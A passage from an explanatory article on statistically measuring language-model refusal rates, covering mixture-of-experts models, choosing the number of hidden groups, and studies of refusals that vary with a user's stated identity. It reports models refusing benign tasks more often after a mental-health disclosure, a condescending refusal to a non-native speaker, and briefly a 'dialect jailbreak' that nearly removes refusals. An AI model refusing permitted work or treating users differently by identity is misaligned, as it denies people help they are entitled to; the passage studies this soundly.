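Statisticians have found "coverage conditions" that prevent such mismatches. For a single numerical covariate, there must be more distinct values than groups. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, which is too few for two groups. A third value helps because the regression assumes that each group's effect follows a straight line (on the logit scale for refusals). In the simulated example, the false lines would predict 7 and −4 at a third value, whereas the true lines give 6 and −3. Three unordered topics would not help, since each topic has its own coefficient and no line connects them. For refusal data, evaluators also need enough answers per prompt to tell the groups apart at each value.

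A better remedy, where possible, is to observe each prompt at both values of the feature. An evaluator who runs every prompt with and without a system prompt can match each group's refusal rate with the system prompt to its rate without it. The beta-blocker trial had the same structure. If the feature belongs to the prompt itself, the evaluator can instead use matched versions of the same request.

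### Single answers and an assumed curve

Some evaluators have one answer per prompt and a covariate with many values, such as a score for how alarming the prompt sounds. If the gate is a logistic curve and the two groups have fixed refusal rates π₁ and π₂, the overall refusal rate rises in an S-shape from π₁ to π₂. The evaluator can then read both rates off the curve, at least if the scores extend far enough in both directions.

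But the evidence for groups comes entirely from the assumption. Single answers would look identical if there were no groups and all prompts with the same score had the same refusal rate, following the same curve. Asking each prompt more than once would reveal the difference. For example, if the curve rises from 2% to 60%, the refusal rate halfway up is 31%. If half the prompts at that score belonged to a group refused 2% of the time and half to a group refused 60% of the time, the language model would refuse 18% of them in both of two attempts, compared with 9.6% if every prompt had the same 31% rate.

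*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates a result that a softmax gate (the multinomial logit used here) can approximate any continuous curve if there are enough groups with constant outcomes. The paper also gives a bound on the error for gates that send each case to a single expert. If the refusal rate rises evenly from 0% to 60% as the score goes from 0 to 1, for example, six groups with constant rates are enough to stay within 5 percentage points of it everywhere, even though the curve contains no groups.

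Including covariates in both the gate and the experts makes single answers harder still to interpret. Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts*, state that this model is identifiable, relying on an earlier result by Grün and Leisch. For single yes-or-no answers, the statement is too strong. Let σ be the logistic function, let u depend on a prompt's length and let v depend on its tone. Suppose that

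P(refusal) = σ(u)σ(v) + (1 − σ(u))(1 − σ(v))

This could mean that length determines a prompt's group, and that an alarming tone raises refusals in one group and lowers them in the other. But exchanging u and v leaves the formula unchanged, so tone could equally well determine the group, with length having opposite effects on refusals in the two groups. Both interpretations satisfy the paper's assumptions and give the same refusal probability for every prompt.

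### How fast the estimates improve

Estimating even an identifiable model can take an impractical amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues study how quickly estimates improve with the number of observations, n, when an analyst fits more groups than exist. Their results, ignoring logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| What the analyst estimates | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
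|---|---|---|
| Outcome probabilities | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Parameters of a true group that several fitted groups share | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| The same, when the covariates have no effect within some group | Slower than any power of n, possibly 1/log n | At 1/log n, 1 million observations instead of 1,000 |

The slowest rate arises because, when a group's refusal rate does not depend on x, a slight change in the gate's slope affects the predictions in almost the same way as a slight change in the expert's slope. The two changes are then hard to tell apart from the data.

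In the running example, x has no effect within either group, so the condition for the slowest rate holds. The evaluator avoids that rate by fitting the correct number of groups and leaving x out of the experts. An evaluator who fitted three groups and included x throughout the model as a precaution could get the slowest rate.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap between predictions and parameters in *Fast Model Selection and Stable Optimization for Softmax-Gated Multinomial-Logistic Mixture of Experts*. When a model has too many groups, its predicted probabilities can be accurate long before the groups' parameters are. A model that predicts refusals well may therefore still have the wrong groups.

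Changing the gate can remove the slowest rate. Nguyen and colleagues restore the rate of n^(−1/4) by transforming the covariate before it enters the gate, for instance with the hyperbolic tangent. This cannot work for a single yes-or-no covariate, because any transformation of it still takes only two values. Pham, Cao and colleagues (2026) obtain the same improvement with a gate built from sigmoid functions in *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function*. Adding a temperature parameter to that gate in the standard way makes the rate slower than any power of n again.

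Estimates can also converge slowly when outcomes are continuous. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2023) found in *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts* that when two fitted groups correspond to the same true group, the error in the gate's slopes shrinks like n^(−1/8), so halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

### What counts as a repeat

All these conditions assume that the answers to a prompt are independent draws. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), repeated answers are nearly identical, so a persona study that uses it effectively has one answer for each combination of persona and prompt, however often it repeats each one.

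Copied answers also make the groups look misleadingly clear. The language model would refuse each prompt either every time or never, so the fitted groups would have refusal rates near 0% and 100%. Those rates would accurately describe the language model at temperature 0, but not how refusals vary in a product that samples its answers.

The simplest way to get genuine repeats is to sample at the product's own temperature. Paraphrases also work, even under greedy decoding. With paraphrases, the groups consist of requests rather than exact wordings, and a request's refusal rate is the share of its wordings that the language model refuses.

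If some styles of paraphrase are riskier than others, each style needs its own refusal rate within each group. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) proves that models of this kind are generically identifiable if there are enough yes-or-no outcomes, meaning that they fail only for exceptional parameter values. *Modeling Missing at Random Neuropsychological Test Scores* (2023) gives a sufficient number of different outcomes, d, when each is a count out of N and the gate contains covariates:

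d ≥ 2⌈log G⌉ + 1, with the logarithm to base N + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. With one answer to each style of paraphrase, three styles are enough for two groups and five for up to four groups. With three styles and five answers to each, the condition allows up to six groups.

### An experiment that could decide

An evaluator can test hidden groups against graded variation in two stages. The first is to sample the usual five answers per prompt. In the running example, about 168 of the 1,000 prompts would draw at least one refusal. The bell curve fitted earlier predicts 169, so this count alone cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

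In the second stage, the evaluator collects 20 new answers to each of those prompts, about 3,400 in all. If there are two groups, prompts in the low-refusal group will be refused 0.4 times on average and those in the high-refusal group 12 times. Only about one prompt should be refused three to six times. Under the bell curve, about 43 prompts should fall in that range, because many prompts have refusal rates between 10% and 40%. A count of 15 would be evidence against both accounts and might mean that there are two groups whose members also differ from one another.

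## How many groups there are, and whether they are real

An evaluator who can't collect 20 new answers per prompt has to judge the number of groups from the answers already collected. Software will fit any of the candidate models without raising an error, including one refusal rate for all prompts, a continuous spread of rates, two groups, and three or more groups.

### Why the ordinary test fails

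Statisticians usually use the likelihood-ratio test to choose between a simple model and a larger one. They double the difference between the two log-likelihoods and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters.

This works only if the simple model corresponds to a single point in the interior of the larger one. A two-group model reduces to one group in many ways. The second group can have a share of zero and any refusal rate, or both groups can have the same rate and any shares. So if there is really one group, some parameters have no true value to estimate, and a share of zero is also at the edge of its permitted range. *A right-truncated Poisson mixture model for analyzing count data* (2025) rules out the standard test for choosing the number of groups because the test's conditions fail in this way.

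The bootstrap test replaces the chi-squared distribution with a simulation. The evaluator fits a one-group model and a two-group model to the real data and records how much the second group improves the likelihood. The evaluator then simulates a few hundred datasets from the fitted one-group model and fits both models to each. If 10 of 500 simulated datasets show an improvement at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 2%. The same procedure can compare two groups with three. But, as with synthetic nulls, if the one-group model gives every prompt the same refusal rate, graded variation between prompts will make the test reject it even without distinct groups.

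### Scores that penalise parameters

Most analysts instead fit several models and choose the one with the lowest score. The two most common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and BIC:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L is the maximised likelihood, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. BIC has the larger penalty whenever n is 8 or more.

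The table shows both scores for the running example, calculated from the rounded counts in the EM calculation and ignoring x. The continuum is a Beta distribution of refusal rates.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all prompts | 1 | −928.4 | 1,859 | 1,864 |
| Continuum | 2 | −674.2 | 1,352 | 1,362 |
| Two groups | 3 | −667.1 | 1,340 | 1,355 |
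| Three groups | 5 | −667.0 | 1,344 | 1,369 |

Both scores correctly favour two groups. Two groups beat a single rate by 509 BIC points, but the continuum beats it by 502, so nearly all of this margin is evidence that prompts differ. Only the remaining 7 points, the margin over the continuum, are evidence for groups. An evaluator who compared only one, two and three groups would not see how small that margin is. In real samples of 1,000 prompts, which vary by chance, two groups would have a better BIC than the continuum roughly 85% of the time. With 200 prompts in the same proportions, the continuum would have the better BIC by 2.5 points.

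The integrated classification likelihood (ICL) also penalises unclear membership. *Shifted asymmetric Laplace mixtures of experts* (2026) describes a version that calculates the likelihood as if each observation belonged to its most probable group. For the two groups above, this raises the score from 1,355 to 1,377. The continuum has only one component, so its score stays at 1,362 and ICL selects it, although the two groups are real. ICL is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who wants only groups that are easy to tell apart, but it is a poor test of whether groups exist.

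A fourth method, held-out likelihood, needs no penalty. The evaluator fits each model to some of the prompts, then calculates the probability the model assigns to the answers to the rest. A model with too many groups has partly fitted noise, so it tends to do worse on the held-out prompts.

The penalty in BIC depends on n, which could be either the 1,000 prompts or the 5,000 responses in the running example. The penalty per parameter is 6.9 with n = 1,000 and 8.5 with n = 5,000. *A Bayesian Finite Mixture Model Approach for Mixed-type Data Clustering* (2026) defines the likelihood as a product over the n units to be clustered and uses the same n in the penalty. The model here groups prompts, so n is 1,000 by that definition. The choice doesn't change the conclusion in this example, since the BIC for two groups is still 5.7 points better than for the continuum with n = 5,000. A report whose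 conclusion depends on the choice should give both results.

### Thousands of candidate models

The number of candidate models grows quickly with the number of covariates. With up to G groups and q covariates, Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter count at most G × 2^q × 2^q models. For up to three groups and five covariates, that is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 models, or 61,440 fits with 20 random starts each. Only 2,080 of these models are distinct, because a one-group model has no gate.

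Neither AIC nor BIC corrects for the number of models tried. If the number of groups is right, the ordinary chi-squared theory usually applies to adding a single covariate to the gate. Then, with 1,000 prompts, AIC would add a useless covariate about 16% of the time and BIC about 0.9%. If all five covariates are useless, the chance of adding at least one is 57% with AIC and 4% with BIC.

One way to shorten the search is to choose the number of groups first, without covariates. *Extending Mixture of Experts Model to Investigate Heterogeneity of Trajectories* follows this approach, citing simulations by Nylund-Gibson and Masyn (2016) and by Diallo and colleagues (2017). Both studies recommended leaving covariates out at this stage and using BIC, especially when the groups are far apart.

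Counting groups without covariates can give too many if a covariate acts directly on refusals. Suppose the running example had no hidden groups, and every prompt without a weapon or drug had a refusal rate of 3.45% and every prompt with one had a rate of 19.4%. Without covariates, BIC would select two groups, which would be the prompts with a weapon or drug and the prompts without one. With x in the experts, one group would be enough. An evaluator who counts groups first should therefore check whether they remain when x is added to the experts.

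The data on teenagers' marijuana use show how much the number of groups can depend on the model used within each group. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter compared four such models by marginal likelihood, a Bayesian measure of fit. It was highest with two groups for three of the models, but the model in which behaviour depended on both age and gender fitted best with three groups, by a factor of about five. In the simplest model, the marginal likelihood was only 1.3 times as high with two groups as with three.

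### Recent methods for counting experts

The theory behind BIC assumes that the data determine the parameters, but this assumption fails when a model has more groups than exist. *Consistent Order Selection under Non-Identifiability and Dependence* (Mendes, 2026) proves that a BIC-type penalty still finds the right number of experts as the data grow, if there is one. The proof covers logistic experts and allows the largest number of experts considered to grow with the sample size n, but more slowly than log n.

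But Mendes's criterion measures squared error in predicting the average outcome. In the running example, a single logistic expert that includes x predicts both averages, 3.45% and 19.4%, exactly. The criterion would therefore select one expert, the number needed to fit the average refusal rates, however much data the evaluator had. The evidence for hidden groups is in how much repeated answers to the same prompt agree, which the criterion does not measure.

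Do, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Dendrograms of Mixing Measures for Softmax-Gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts*, avoid fitting a separate model for each number of groups. They fit one model with too many groups, merge the two most similar, and repeat. The distance between two groups depends on their sizes as well as their parameters. In the version for categorical outcomes by Tran and colleagues, leaving out the gate, it is

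distance = (share₁ × share₂) / (share₁ + share₂) × (difference in logits)²

Suppose a fit to the running example splits the high-refusal group into two halves with refusal rates of 58% and 62%. The distance between the halves is 0.0006. After they merge, the distance between the high- and low-refusal groups is about 1.4. The method favours the level where the closest groups are far apart and the likelihood is still high.

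In simulations with two true groups and a small amount of contaminating data, AIC, BIC and ICL chose too many groups as the sample grew, while the merging method still often found two. Do and colleagues also analysed water use in 233 maize plants of different genotypes. BIC and ICL chose one group, the merging method chose two, and AIC chose 18, which means about 400 parameters for 233 plants. The merging method's criterion covers only two or more groups, so it could not have chosen one, as BIC and ICL did, although Do and colleagues present its choice of two as a success. An evaluator therefore can't use it to tell whether there are any groups at all. Using it also means treating a very small group as a sign of overfitting, a worrying assumption for safety data.

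Tran and colleagues compared the criteria using 5,000 protein pairs, predicting whether the two proteins in each pair interact. They selected two experts with ICL, three with the merging method, and four with AIC and BIC. On a separate sample, the cross-validated F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.66 with two experts to 0.80 with three or four and 0.83 with six. Someone interested only in prediction could reasonably use six, but that would be little evidence of how many kinds of protein pair exist.

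*On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports error rates for a Bayesian score, the evidence lower bound. Each row below summarises 100 simulated datasets of 500 observations with continuous outcomes. The boundaries between the experts' regions were either blurred or sharp.

| True number of experts | Boundary | Correct | Too many | Too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 100% | 0% | 0% |
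| 2 | Blurred | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| 2 | Sharp | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | Blurred | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | Sharp | 78% | 22% | 0% |

The experts had the right form, which favours the method. It still reported at least one spurious group in 16% to 27% of the datasets with two or three true experts.

### Where spurious groups come from

A skewed continuum is probably the most important source of spurious groups. Kim and Wang (2017), in *Class Enumeration and Parameter Recovery of Growth Mixture Modeling*, cite Bauer and Curran (2003) for the warning that violated assumptions can produce an extra class. Researchers use the same mixture models both to find subpopulations and to approximate non-normal distributions, as Kim and Wang also note, and the fitted model looks the same in both cases.

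Suppose there are no groups, and refusal rates follow the Beta distribution fitted above, in which higher rates are steadily rarer. If an evaluator fits models with one, two and three groups to 1,000 prompts, the two-group model typically has the best BIC. One group contains 10% of the prompts and has a refusal rate of 52%, and the other has a rate of 1.6%. This looks almost exactly like the running example, where the groups are real. More data makes the error worse, since with 5,000 prompts the three-group model typically has the best BIC. If the evaluator also fits a Beta distribution to the 1,000 prompts, its BIC is better than the two-group model's by about 15 points.

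An expert of the wrong form has a similar effect. The binomial expert assumes that all prompts in a group have the same refusal rate. If the rates in the high-refusal group range from 30% to 90%, a large enough sample will lead BIC to split it. Several simulations with continuous outcomes show this kind of error:

- In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), the data came from two skewed groups, but the fitted experts were symmetric. BIC chose far more than two.
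- *A discomfort-informed adaptive Gibbs sampler for finite mixture models* (2025) describes 1,000 observations from four groups. All the methods tested found five, because they wrongly assumed that the two measurements were uncorrelated within a group.
- *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) reports that a likelihood-ratio test with the wrong error distribution chose four groups instead of three more often than the correct version did. This happened with 225 units. With 50, the usual mistake was to choose two.

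The last result shows that the opposite error, choosing too few groups, is common in small samples. *A right-truncated Poisson mixture model for analyzing count data* likewise found that BIC tends to make this error when data are scarce, and that AIC is then more accurate.

When no candidate model has the right form, there may be no true number of groups. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) shows that, with enough data, AIC and BIC then choose a number that gives the closest approximation among the candidates. According to the paper, there is no known general proof that BIC would choose the smallest such number.

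Near-duplicate prompts can also create groups. Suppose a test set contains 500 prompts and a near-copy of each, and the model answers both versions the same way. BIC accepts a third group with two extra parameters only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than log n, which is 6.2 for 500 prompts and 6.9 for 1,000. A gain of 4 on the originals is too small, but the copies double it to 8, so BIC accepts the group even though the evaluator has learned nothing new. Mendes's theorem allows some dependence between observations, but earlier errors must not help predict whether the next one will be positive or negative. A template that triggers refusals breaks this requirement, because a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the next. If 20 prompts in a fitted group come from one template, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

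Finally, the fitting algorithm may have stopped too early. If the two-group fit is stuck at a poor solution and the three-group fit isn't, the third group will seem to explain an improvement that two groups could have achieved. Tran and colleagues found that EM and several gradient methods often stopped at poor solutions when the model had more experts than there were groups in the data. Larger models therefore need at least as many random starts as smaller ones.

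### One, two or three kinds of drinker

These problems arose in a psychology experiment, *Alcohol craving under stress in healthy young men* (Wittgens, Kräplin and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 288 men to a stressful task, which included a mock job interview in front of an audience, or to a calm version of it. Stress raised craving by an average of 2.35 points on a questionnaire scale. The researchers then fitted mixtures of regressions to data from 282 of the men to see whether the effect differed between hidden classes.

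| Classes | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −971.21 | 1954.43 | 1976.28 | – |
| 2 | −955.08 | 1934.17 | 1977.87 | 0.301 |
| 3 | −947.53 | 1931.06 | 1996.61 | 0.391 |

Wittgens and colleagues write that BIC supported two classes and AIC three, and they chose two. But in their table, BIC is lowest for one class, though by only 1.6 points, so it barely favours one class over two. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test would have been badly misleading here. It would have favoured three classes, with p-values of about 0.000015 for two classes against one and about 0.02 for three against two.

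In the two-class model, stress raised craving by 5.37 points in one class and lowered it by 2.70 in the other. In the three-class model, the smallest class had 22 men, and only one class showed a clear effect, an increase of 6.16 points. A class in which stress clearly reduces craving therefore appears only if the analyst chooses two classes. Entropy measures how clearly the model assigns people to classes, and a value of 1 means perfect separation. At 0.301, many assignments were little better than guesses.

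The men in the class with increased craving were also more anxious and depressed and had less self-control, which suggests that the split is real. But dividing the men into two classes would produce the same contrast if the effect of stress simply grew with anxiety. Wittgens and colleagues added the class analysis after collecting the data, and they acknowledge that the evidence for two distinct classes is not conclusive. An evaluator who found 22 unusual prompts among 282 should likewise describe them as candidates for further testing.

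### Groups as summaries

Defenders of mixture models can reply that groups can be useful without being natural kinds. Doctors divide blood pressure into normal and high, although it varies continuously. A developer may likewise find "10% of benign prompts have a refusal rate of about 52%" easier to act on than the parameters of a Beta distribution.

Whether such a summary is good enough depends on the question. The table compares predictions for the continuum with those of the two-group model fitted to it.

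| Answers so far | Chance that the next attempt is refused, continuum | Same, two-group summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal in 1 attempt | 43% | 41% |
| 2 refusals in 5 attempts | 32% | 48% |
| 5 refusals in 5 attempts | 77% | 52% |

The summary works well for a user whose first attempt was refused, but not for the prompts with the most refusals, because it gives all of them the same rate. A developer who relied on it would think a prompt refused all five times has an even chance of success next time.

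The defence seems right but limited, and it changes how an evaluator should choose and report the number of groups. If the groups are only a summary, the evaluator should choose as many as the decision requires and say that the boundaries were drawn for convenience. BIC is not much help here, because the number of groups it selects for a continuum grows with the sample. Claims such as "there are two kinds of prompt" require evidence that the prompts do not lie on a continuum.

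### Checks before reporting a group

The most useful check is to simulate several hundred datasets from a fitted continuum, which can be a Beta distribution or a multilevel model with the covariates. With the continuum above, BIC would choose two or three groups over a single rate in practically every simulated dataset, so the same result in the real data would not be evidence of types. The difference in log-likelihood between the two-group model and the continuum is more informative. It is about +7 in the running example but would average about −4 in datasets simulated from the continuum, with a standard deviation of 3, so a value of +7 would be very rare.

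Resampling shows whether the result depends on a few prompts. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's answers together, and repeats the analysis a few hundred times. If prompts share templates, the evaluator should draw whole templates instead. The evaluator can then report the share of repetitions that produced the same number of groups, and how often each pair of prompts fell in the same group. A group that disappears in half the repetitions is too unstable to report as a finding. Stability alone doesn't prove that the groups are distinct types, though, since a large sample from a continuum will also divide at nearly the same place each time.

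Testing predictions on new prompts is harder to pass by luck, but it needs a lot of data. With 200 new prompts in the running example, the true two-group model would assign the answers a higher probability than the continuum model would about 80% of the time. With 1,000 new prompts, it would do so about 97% of the time. A few dozen held-out prompts could show that refusal rates differ between prompts, but would rarely show whether those rates form two groups or a continuum.

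## Whether the difference comes from the user, the prompt or the judge

A hidden group that passes these checks still shows only an association between covariates and labels. Suppose an evaluator fits a mixture-of-experts regression to a real product's logs, and the gate shows that users from one country are more likely to belong to the high-refusal group. The gate's coefficient could be the same whether the language model refuses more often because of their nationality, they ask about more sensitive topics, or they write in a language in which the judge often mistakes answers for refusals.

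Two groups can get different refusal rates solely because they ask different questions. Suppose a model refuses 20% of questions about medication and 2% of all other questions, whoever asks. If medication accounts for 10% of men's questions and 40% of women's, the model refuses men 3.8% of the time and women 9.2%. Women do get more refusals, but training the model to ignore gender would not help them. Composition adjustment would remove the difference if the evaluator had recorded the topic of each question.

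*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines 450 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About 31% contained a refusal, though the way the researchers selected conversations inflated this figure. The refusal rate differed sharply depending on what the user wanted. GPT-3.5 appeared to refuse more often than GPT-4 (36.0% against 27.2%, p = 0.049), but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.079) after the researchers accounted for several conversations coming from the same IP address.

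An evaluator can rule out differences in requests by sending the same prompt with different identities:

effect on prompt i = P(refusal | prompt i, identity a) − P(refusal | prompt i, identity b)

The average of these differences is the effect of stating one identity instead of the other. This may differ from the effect of having that identity, since real users seldom say who they are before asking a question.

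### Stating who is asking

Four studies use versions of this design. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 a short self-introduction, then a sensitive request. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions.

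*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested AI agents on 176 harmful tasks and their benign counterparts. The user provided no biography, an ordinary one, or the same one plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had two open models complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics for a user who was a Black, White or Singaporean man.

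| Study | Model | Request | Refusal rate by stated identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Defend a conservative position | Liberal 76%, conservative 44% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Defend a liberal position | Conservative 68%, liberal 40% |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | Multiple-choice question | Less educated non-native speaker almost 11%, no biography 3.61% |
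| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | GPT-4 | Multiple-choice question | Less educated non-native speaker 0.03%, no biography 0.19% |
| Yildirim | Claude Opus 4.5 | Benign task | Mental health condition 46.0%, ordinary biography 38.1% |
| Yildirim | GPT-5.2 | Harmful task | Mental health condition 59.1%, ordinary biography 52.8% |
| Yildirim | GPT-5 mini | Harmful task | Mental health condition 47.2%, ordinary biography 50.0% |
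| Haq and Saldías | Gemma 3 12B | Complete a sentence | Black 7.5 points higher than White |
| Haq and Saldías | Qwen3-VL 8B | Complete a sentence | 0% for every identity |

The differences for GPT-3.5 are the largest, partly because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some test personas and answered for others. Including requests that it always answered or always refused would have reduced the average difference.

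ChatGPT also wrote the introductions, in sets of five. When Li and colleagues compared two sets for the same ethnicity, refusal rates for requests for dangerous or illegal information differed significantly. The gaps by age, gender and ethnicity for these requests may therefore come partly from the particular introductions used. Political requests showed no such difference between sets, so the political results are more convincing. GPT-3.5 also treated fans of American football teams with conservative fan bases more like conservatives (correlation 0.42), which suggests that a user can signal an identity without stating it.

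Of the models Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested, only Claude 3 Opus clearly refused less educated non-native speakers more often. In one case it said that a question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect.

In Yildirim's study, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of benign tasks when given no biography and 46.0% when the biography mentioned mental illness. An ordinary biography, with a job and some hobbies, accounted for more than half of that 18-point rise. Without this control, the whole rise would have looked like a reaction to mental illness.

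The remaining 7.9 points correspond to a net change of 14 tasks. Chance could reasonably explain this change if 44 tasks went from answered to refused and 30 went the other way, but it would be a very poor explanation if 14 went from answered to refused and none went the other way. Yildirim describes the effects of the disclosure as modest and not uniformly reliable after correction for multiple tests. Disclosing a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect in the three models tested, so the effect may be specific to mental health.

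Haq and Saldías's result depends on what counts as a refusal. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Users who said they were White received the most explicit refusals (15), while users who said they were Black received the most evasions (630). Whatever the cause of an evasion, the user has to ask again. Haq and Saldías attribute the evasions to safety guardrails, but Gemma may have failed to process an unfinished sentence correctly.

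They also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which refusals nearly disappeared when the user wrote in African American Vernacular English or Singlish instead of stating an identity. For the American dialect, their counts suggest that leaving out the biography is enough to explain the drop. It drew 116 evasions, compared with 95 for a plain prompt in standard English without a biography. Singlish drew only 16, but a single sentence represented the dialect.

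Gemma refused 706 of the prompts for some users but not others, which suggests that the average effect of 7.5 points comes from a minority of sensitive prompts. A mixture-of-experts regression with stated identity as a covariate in the experts could estimate the size of this minority, but this experiment collected only one answer to each prompt under each identity.

### Personas that are not the user

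*No for Some, Yes for Others* asks models how, for example, a Black person would classify a text, so its results sometimes apply to users only by analogy. A model that declines to guess what Black people find offensive may be avoiding a stereotype rather than denying anyone a service.

The experiment covered 15 personas, 16 open models, three tasks and nine wordings. Average refusal rates were 1.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, rates varied by model from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87.4% for Llama 2 13B. Average rates by persona ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. The model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The paper concludes that earlier research had overestimated persona effects.

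That conclusion is reasonable for research that compares personas using one model and one task. But the ranking depends on which models the researchers included, and personas would have looked more important if those models had similar refusal rates. A user normally deals with one model at a time, so differences between models do not reduce a persona gap within that model.

The ranking also leaves out the effects of combining factors. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and about 0.03% of those without one. Nearly all its refusals came from the three wordings that left the form of the answer open, where it refused 39.7% of prompts with a persona. The model refused often only when a prompt had both a persona and an open wording, and the paper's regression cannot represent this interaction.

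*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* assigns the persona to the model. The researchers told four Chinese models to speak exactly like a given character and then say something good, bad or toxic about one of 240 social groups, and they collected over 1.4 million outputs. Wherever refusal rates for male and female characters differed by a statistically significant amount, the models refused more often when playing women. But the characters also differed in occupation and reputation, so the comparison does not isolate gender.

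The labelling rule can enlarge such gaps. The study counted a prompt as refused only if the model refused all three attempts. Under this rule, true refusal rates of 60% and 90% become 22% and 73%, so a 30-point gap becomes a 51-point gap. The paper also reports that refusal rates fell over ten identical requests, although the models had no memory of the earlier ones. This is likely due to the counting rule, because the share of prompts that a model has refused every time cannot rise as requests are added.

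Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, requested jokes told by one kind of person about another, then exchanged the two. The refusal rates of Claude 3.5 Haiku differed by 67.5 percentage points between jokes by wealthy people about poor people and the reverse. Exchanging the roles changes the target as well as the speaker, however, and models protect some targets more than others. Kim and colleagues therefore also calculate

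speaker effect = refusal rate with speaker and target named − refusal rate with only the target named

The largest increase they highlight is 20 points, for straight people joking about bisexual people. Naming a blind speaker lowered refusals by an average of 15.6 points. Swapping the speaker and target produced much larger differences, which therefore probably come mostly from the target. The speaker and target are both part of the requested joke, so the experiment does not show how the models treat blind or straight users.

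### When the answer should depend on the user

Equal refusal rates are not always the right goal. Telling most people what dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem is dangerous gives them ordinary medical information, but telling someone who is suicidal could endanger them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark of such requests with 157 user profiles based on medical conditions and criminal records. It pairs 1,507 instructions with users for whom an answer would be risky, and 429 with ordinary users, such as a healthy man without a criminal record.

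| | Refusal rate, risky for this user | Refusal rate, ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

On average, these models responded almost the same way to both kinds of user. The columns do not cover exactly the same instructions, so small differences between them mean little, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses clearly depended on the user's profile.

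It is sometimes debatable whether a model should have refused. U-SafeBench treats helping a person with depression to buy ingredients for a margarita as unsafe. Many people with depression would find a refusal insulting, and a brief warning might serve them better, but the benchmark scores only whether the model refuses. Yildirim treats extra refusals after a mental health disclosure as undesirable when the task is benign. A tendency to refuse more often after such disclosures could therefore improve a model's score on U-SafeBench and worsen it on Yildirim's benchmark.

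A difference seems proper when what the user has disclosed makes a particular answer considerably more dangerous. Depression is relevant to a question about lethal doses but not to most office work. An evaluator can run every prompt with and without the disclosure, then compare topics to see whether the extra refusals are concentrated where the disclosure matters. If refusals rise equally on all topics, the model is probably reacting to the disclosure itself rather than to the risk.

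Age is a less disputed reason for a model to treat users differently. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, includes a prompt in which a teenager who finds an AI easier to talk to than classmates asks it to play a permanent companion called Nyx. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed. Across the whole benchmark, it failed 31.9% of prompts and GPT-5.5 failed 21.7%. The same request from an adult would raise fewer concerns. By the same reasoning, it may have been desirable that GPT-3.5 refused requests for dangerous information more often when the user was a minor.

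### Errors that differ between groups

Swapping identities on the same prompt does not help if the judge makes different errors for different groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Their original detector searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals about North Koreans in which Llama used a curly one. It would have counted 38 refusals against 33, a ratio of 1.15.

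Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 used stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" least often with minors, whom it tended to redirect gently instead. A keyword detector would therefore have made minors look like the least refused age group, even for requests where a judge based on GPT-4o found that the model refused minors more often than adults.

Some bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which removes unequal refusals from the data. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and applied seven automated bias detectors, but none identified the disparity. One seemed to, but only because its list of hateful words includes "can", which it matched in "I can't". A detector that scores one response at a time cannot show that a model refuses one group more often than another, so the evaluator has to compare refusal rates between groups.

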